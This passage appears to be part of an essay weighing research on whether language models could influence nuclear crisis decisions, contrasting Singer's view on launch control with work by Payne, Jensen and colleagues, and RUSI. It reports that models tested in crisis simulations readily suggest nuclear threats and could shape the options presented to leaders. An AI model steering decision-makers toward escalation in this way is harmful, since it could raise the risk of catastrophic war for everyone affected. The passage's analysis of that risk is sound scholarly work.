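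Singer is persuasive about launch decisions, but he assumes that leaders always want to keep control. Schwartz and Horowitz's work suggests that a leader trying to make an opponent back down may gain by appearing to give it up. This exception is probably rare, because the gain among MPs was small and the leader would risk a war they could no longer stop.

Singer's objection applies more to the headlines than to the research. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues reject the idea. They reply that models can still influence the assessments and options that reach a leader. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* agrees with Singer about launches but expects AI to change how people think about escalation and risk. Singer anticipates part of this argument by saying that leaders would not blindly follow a machine. But an adviser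 can influence a decision without being followed blindly, for instance by adding a nuclear threat to a list of options that would otherwise not have included one.

How much this happens is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues identify the Maven Smart System as an AI system that the US military used in the war against Iran. It mainly finds and sorts targets, which is different from advising on nuclear strategy. Jensen and colleagues say only that language models are "entering" defence work and "may" shape what decision-makers see.

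No experiment has yet put experienced planners through the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compared what they recommend. Payne and Jensen's team tested models without human decision-makers, and the West Point study tested people who received simple advice about aircraft. Until someone runs that experiment, nobody can say whether a model that readily suggests nuclear threats would make a human staff more likely to issue one.
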